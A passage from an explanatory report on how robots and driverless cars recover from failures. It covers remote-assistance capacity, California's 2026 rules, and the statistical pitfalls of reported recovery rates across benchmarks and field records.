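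Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. If every car were on the road and each answer took 30 seconds, the agents could keep up as long as each car asked no more than once every 21 minutes. This estimate overstates capacity in a surge, because Waymo's software sends each request only to an agent trained for that type of request. It may understate capacity on ordinary days, when most cars resolve their question before an agent replies. By November the fleet had grown by half, and at the February ratio of 43 cars per agent it would need about 105 agents on duty.

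If a self-driving Aurora truck requests help and gets no answer, it should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, according to a letter for the company, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Zoox tracks how busy its operators are and can add staff or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Withdrawing vehicles early is the response needed in the queue example, but Zoox didn't disclose how busy its operators have to be before it acts.

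At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars or a date for increasing its capacity. Axios reported in March 2026 that Markey had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and was working on legislation.

California requires driverless-car companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also send electronic orders that close an area to driverless cars. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* records. The time limit would have helped the city staff who waited almost an hour, but it covers only answering the call, so firefighters may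 still have to wait for the car to move.

### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

Three days after those provisions took effect, Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco again. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) also describes the breakdowns.

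As in the blackout, one cause affected many cars at once, but faster answers from remote agents wouldn't have moved a car with a flat battery. Someone has to drive out to it through the same gridlock and tow or charge it, so a retrieval crew can handle far fewer cars than a remote agent can. If each retrieval takes half an hour, ten crews would need just over three hours to collect 63 cars, the number retrieved after the blackout. Remote staff can help only beforehand, by sending cars out of the area while they still have enough charge.

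## How far can reported recovery rates be trusted?

A recovery rate is the share of failures, or of chances to recover, after which the robot still completed its task. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count failures differently, often run few trials and usually choose which failures to test. A robot with a reported rate of 60% may therefore be better at recovering than one with a reported rate of 90%.

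### Three percentages from eight recoveries

In the SO-101 trials, π0.5 and Wall-X, two of the networks Yu and Qiu tested, each recovered eight times. The table divides that count by three different totals.

| Eight recoveries as a share of | π0.5 | Wall-X |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 10% of 80 | 10% of 80 |
| Trials in which the arm failed or recovered | 19% of 43 | 17% of 47 |
| Chances to recover, as the researchers judged them | 31% of 26 | 21% of 39 |

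The middle row assumes that each recovery happened in a separate successful trial. π0.5 has a clear lead only in the last row, the rate that Yu and Qiu report. Its 18 missed chances can account for at most 18 of its 35 failed trials, so at least 17 failures weren't counted as chances to recover. A network can therefore get a higher recovery rate simply because more of its failures look impossible to recover from.

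Dividing recoveries by all trials shows how much recovery adds to the robot's overall success. An owner who wants to know how often the robot recovers after something goes wrong needs the share of all failures that end in recovery. For studying the recovery skill itself, it is useful to count only the cases researchers judged to be chances to recover, provided they explain what they counted as a chance.

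Reported rates also depend on the size of the task being counted. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) describes a supermarket robot that placed over 98% of 724 objects correctly but completed only 87% of its 70 stocking tasks, which averaged about ten objects each. In the same runs, a person had to step in for just one task.

Definitions of success vary even more. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands. Of the 98 with a stated success criterion, no two had the same one. One required the hand to hold an object for 20 seconds, another for half a second. A hand that dropped a cup after five seconds would fail the first test and pass the second.

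### What 20 successes in 20 trials show

Lu and colleagues' humanoid got up in all 20 of its attempts on flat ground. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 14%. The test therefore rules out failure rates above 14% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For n successes in n trials, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Even when a robot recovers in 40 out of 40 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 7% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, a robot that falls once a day would be stuck on the floor about twice a month.

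The revised CarryOn skill succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate from 70% to 97%. This range is a 95% confidence interval calculated with the Wilson method, a standard method that remains reliable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

According to *Physical AI*, researchers need about 356 trials of each policy to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that tests of robot manipulation often use only 10 to 60 trials. Abuelsamen found the number of trials stated for only 70 of 113 methods.

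*EgoRecovery* (2026), which trains robots partly on people's demonstrations of recovery, is a good example of how to report such results. It reports 42 recoveries in 80 trials, a rate of 52.5%, with an uncertainty interval of 41.7% to 63.1%. A simpler method using the same number of demonstrations recovered in 36 of 80 trials, and the two intervals overlap heavily. However, *EgoRecovery* did better with each of six amounts of human data, which is more persuasive than any single comparison.

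These calculations assume that trials are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, doesn't reset the scene between jobs, so a badly placed part may spoil several jobs in a row. It recommends treating each run as one observation or allowing for the dependence between jobs. For runs of m jobs each, a common approximation for the number of independent trials that n jobs are worth is

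n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between jobs in the same run. If ρ is 0.3, a hundred jobs in ten runs of ten are worth only about 27 independent trials.

The LEAF tests have a similar problem because they include three versions of each task. After allowing for this, Xie and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, so the small gap between their first-attempt scores is no reason to prefer either.

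### When the same failure repeats

If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeds 45% of the time would succeed within three attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.55³ ≈ 0.83). On the LEAF tasks that reset, GPT-6 Astra started at 45% but reached only 62% without memory of earlier attempts.

A model tends to fail the hardest cases every time, and for the same reason. In one task, the robot had to avoid stacking things on an empty carton that couldn't bear the load. After a collapse, the next attempt also ended in a collapse 15 times out of 17, even though the models kept their memory of earlier attempts.

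This could produce the 62% if, for example, GPT-6 Astra can't solve 36% of the cases without a hint and has a 71% chance of success on each attempt at the rest. It would then succeed in about 45% of cases on the first attempt and 62% within three. More attempts would never raise its success rate above 64%, whereas the formula for independent attempts predicts over 99% after eight.

When Xie and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 twice on the same failed case with the same feedback, the two results matched in 54 of 60 pairs. Repeating one test case many times is therefore a poor substitute for testing many cases.

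### RoboRecover and the choice of failures

In the CarryOn tests, the experimenters caused the failures. This makes a test easy to repeat, but the failures may differ from those the robot causes on its own.

In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 2,000 points at which a simulated task had gone wrong. The simulator replays the recorded movements up to one of these points and then hands control to the policy under test, so every policy starts from the same state. Half the cases come from LIBERO and half from RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots. The researchers set aside 200 from each for testing.

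All the RoboTwin cases come from runs in which a policy failed on its own. For LIBERO, the researchers also added random errors to the arm's early movements, and people deliberately steered the arm into trouble. The table compares six policies on the LIBERO tasks.

| Policy | Success from the normal start | Success from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.8% | 48.0% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.8% | 52.1% |
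| Fast-WAM | 96.8% | 54.0% |
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.7% | 46.8% |
| π0 | 85.2% | 37.8% |

UnifoLM had the best ordinary score but ranked only fourth at recovery. π0.5 was the best at recovery here but the worst on RoboTwin, at 32.6%, so recovery rates can vary between benchmarks even within the same family of models. For comparison, a person controlling the arm completed 82% of 50 LIBERO cases.

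These figures don't estimate how often the policies would recover in everyday use. Li and colleagues left out irreversible damage and kept a case only if four reference policies, with five tries each, succeeded between 2 and 18 times in total. This filter removes cases that are poor for comparing policies, but also the easiest and hardest failures. A case in which all the reference policies failed, as often happened with the six models tested on the hardest level of *LIBERO-RECOVER*, would have been excluded.

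Recovery rates also depend on which policy produced the failures. On RoboTwin, policies recovered in only 15% to 20% of the cases drawn from their own failures, while the best other policy recovered in 58% to 70% of the same cases. Li and colleagues conclude that many failures are specific to one policy. That is plausible, but part of the gap arises because they discarded any point from which the original policy got back on track and picked the best alternative after seeing the results.

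The source of the test cases can also change a ranking. On the 42 LIBERO test cases taken from policies' own runs, Cosmos-Policy recovered 70.5% of the time and π0.5 58.1%. But 12 of those cases came from π0.5's failures and none from Cosmos-Policy's. Without those 12, π0.5 leads by 69% to 62%, although 30 cases are too few to show which policy recovers more often.

The mix of cases also affects how policies rank. On RoboTwin, the policy LingBot-VA recovered most often overall, but Fast-WAM came first when all nine types of failure had equal weight. One of those types had only two cases, so each of those two cases has a large effect on the equally weighted result.

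Testing a robot on its own failures best shows what its owner will experience, but it makes robots harder to compare. If engineers train a robot to avoid failures that are easy to recover from, only hard ones remain, and its recovery rate may fall even though the robot has improved. Testing several robots on a shared set of failures avoids this problem, so a buyer needs both kinds of test.

### Resets that people or simulators provide

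When Li and colleagues started π0.5 from the state 30 steps before each failure point, its success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0%. This reset puts the objects back as well as the arm, which would take a person on a real table. They keep this result separate from their main comparison because the reset changes the starting state.

Human resets can make a real robot look more independent than it is. Tommoro Robotics' *Habilis-β* (2026) criticises tests that measure one attempt at a time from a carefully prepared scene. The company instead ran a humanoid on a logistics task for an hour and counted each time a person had to step in. It reports the mean time between interventions, which is the length of the run divided by the number of interventions.

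The company reports that the robot completed 124 tasks, with a success rate of 82.7% and an average of 137 seconds between interventions. These figures imply about 150 attempts, 26 failures and 26 interventions. A person apparently had to restart the robot after every failed attempt, as the test's rules required when an attempt ran out of time. The 82.7% includes any attempts in which the robot corrected a slip in time, but it doesn't show that the robot could recover from a failed attempt by itself. The same calculation for π0.5, which succeeded in 19.6% of its attempts, gives 78 failures and 78 interventions.

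### Records from warehouses and streets

The most detailed field record is *Stow* (2025), which covers 100,000 attempts by robots to pack items into fabric shelves at a large e-commerce warehouse. People checked the outcome of each attempt.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.9% | The robot fetched the next item |
| Item not stored but still in the gripper | 9.3% | The robot returned it for a later attempt |
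| Defect, such as a dropped or damaged item | 4.8% | Drops and damage needed a person |

The robot dealt safely with about two thirds of its failures. The figures count attempts, so they don't show how often a returned item was eventually stored. At the robots' average rate of 224 stored items an hour, the defect rate comes to about a dozen per robot per hour. Most defects were drops, and only 0.24% of all attempts damaged anything.

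*Stow* also shows why a high success rate can be the wrong goal. When elastic bands still partly covered the opening of a shelf, the robot went ahead because 60% of those attempts succeeded. But failing to separate the bands caused 19% of the drops, and the researchers plan to change this behaviour before using more robots. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) similarly distinguishes between types of failure. An item left in its container is a minor problem because the robot can try again, whereas a dropped item may require a person's help or get in another robot's way.

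Public records of autonomous road vehicle failures mostly cover those that caused harm. California's new rules should help. According to the California DMV, companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven, which would let outsiders calculate failure rates per mile. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the changes the most significant since 2018.

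For pavement delivery robots, some key figures rest on company statements alone. *CostNav* (2025), which estimates the cost of running such robots, takes its rate of physical assistance from Serve Robotics. The company stated that, as of January 2024, it had to send an employee to a robot in fewer than 1 in 500 cases. This figure excludes help from remote operators, and an outsider would need the company's logs to check it. Comparable records from private homes are hard to find. Banerjee and colleagues' feeding robot, for instance, went into the homes of only two users.

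### What a good report would contain

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting the number of runs, the starting conditions, the success criteria and a description of the failures, along with a statistical analysis. For recovery, a buyer also needs to know how serious the failures were, how long recovery took, what harm it did and how much human time it used. Two invented robots with the same recovery rate show why:

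| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 100 |
| Recoveries without help | 90 | 90 |
| Typical recovery time | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Glasses broken during recovery | 0 | 5 |
| Human time for the other 10 failures | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

Recovery times should include the slowest cases, which are missing from Waymo's figures for the San Francisco blackout.

To measure harm, researchers need to know what would have happened without the recovery attempt. *Back on Track* (2026) does this in simulation by counting the runs that an intervention rescued and the runs that it spoiled. Until an alarm goes off, the robot moves exactly as it would have without the recovery system, so any difference in outcome comes from the intervention. On a real robot, researchers can't repeat a run as exactly, but they can switch recovery on and off at random and compare the results.

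Few studies log human time, although it is easy to do. In Liu and colleagues' session with four robots, people controlled the robots for about six minutes in total, and the robots completed 22 of 31 attempts by themselves. That is about 17 seconds of human control per completed task, not counting any time people spent watching.
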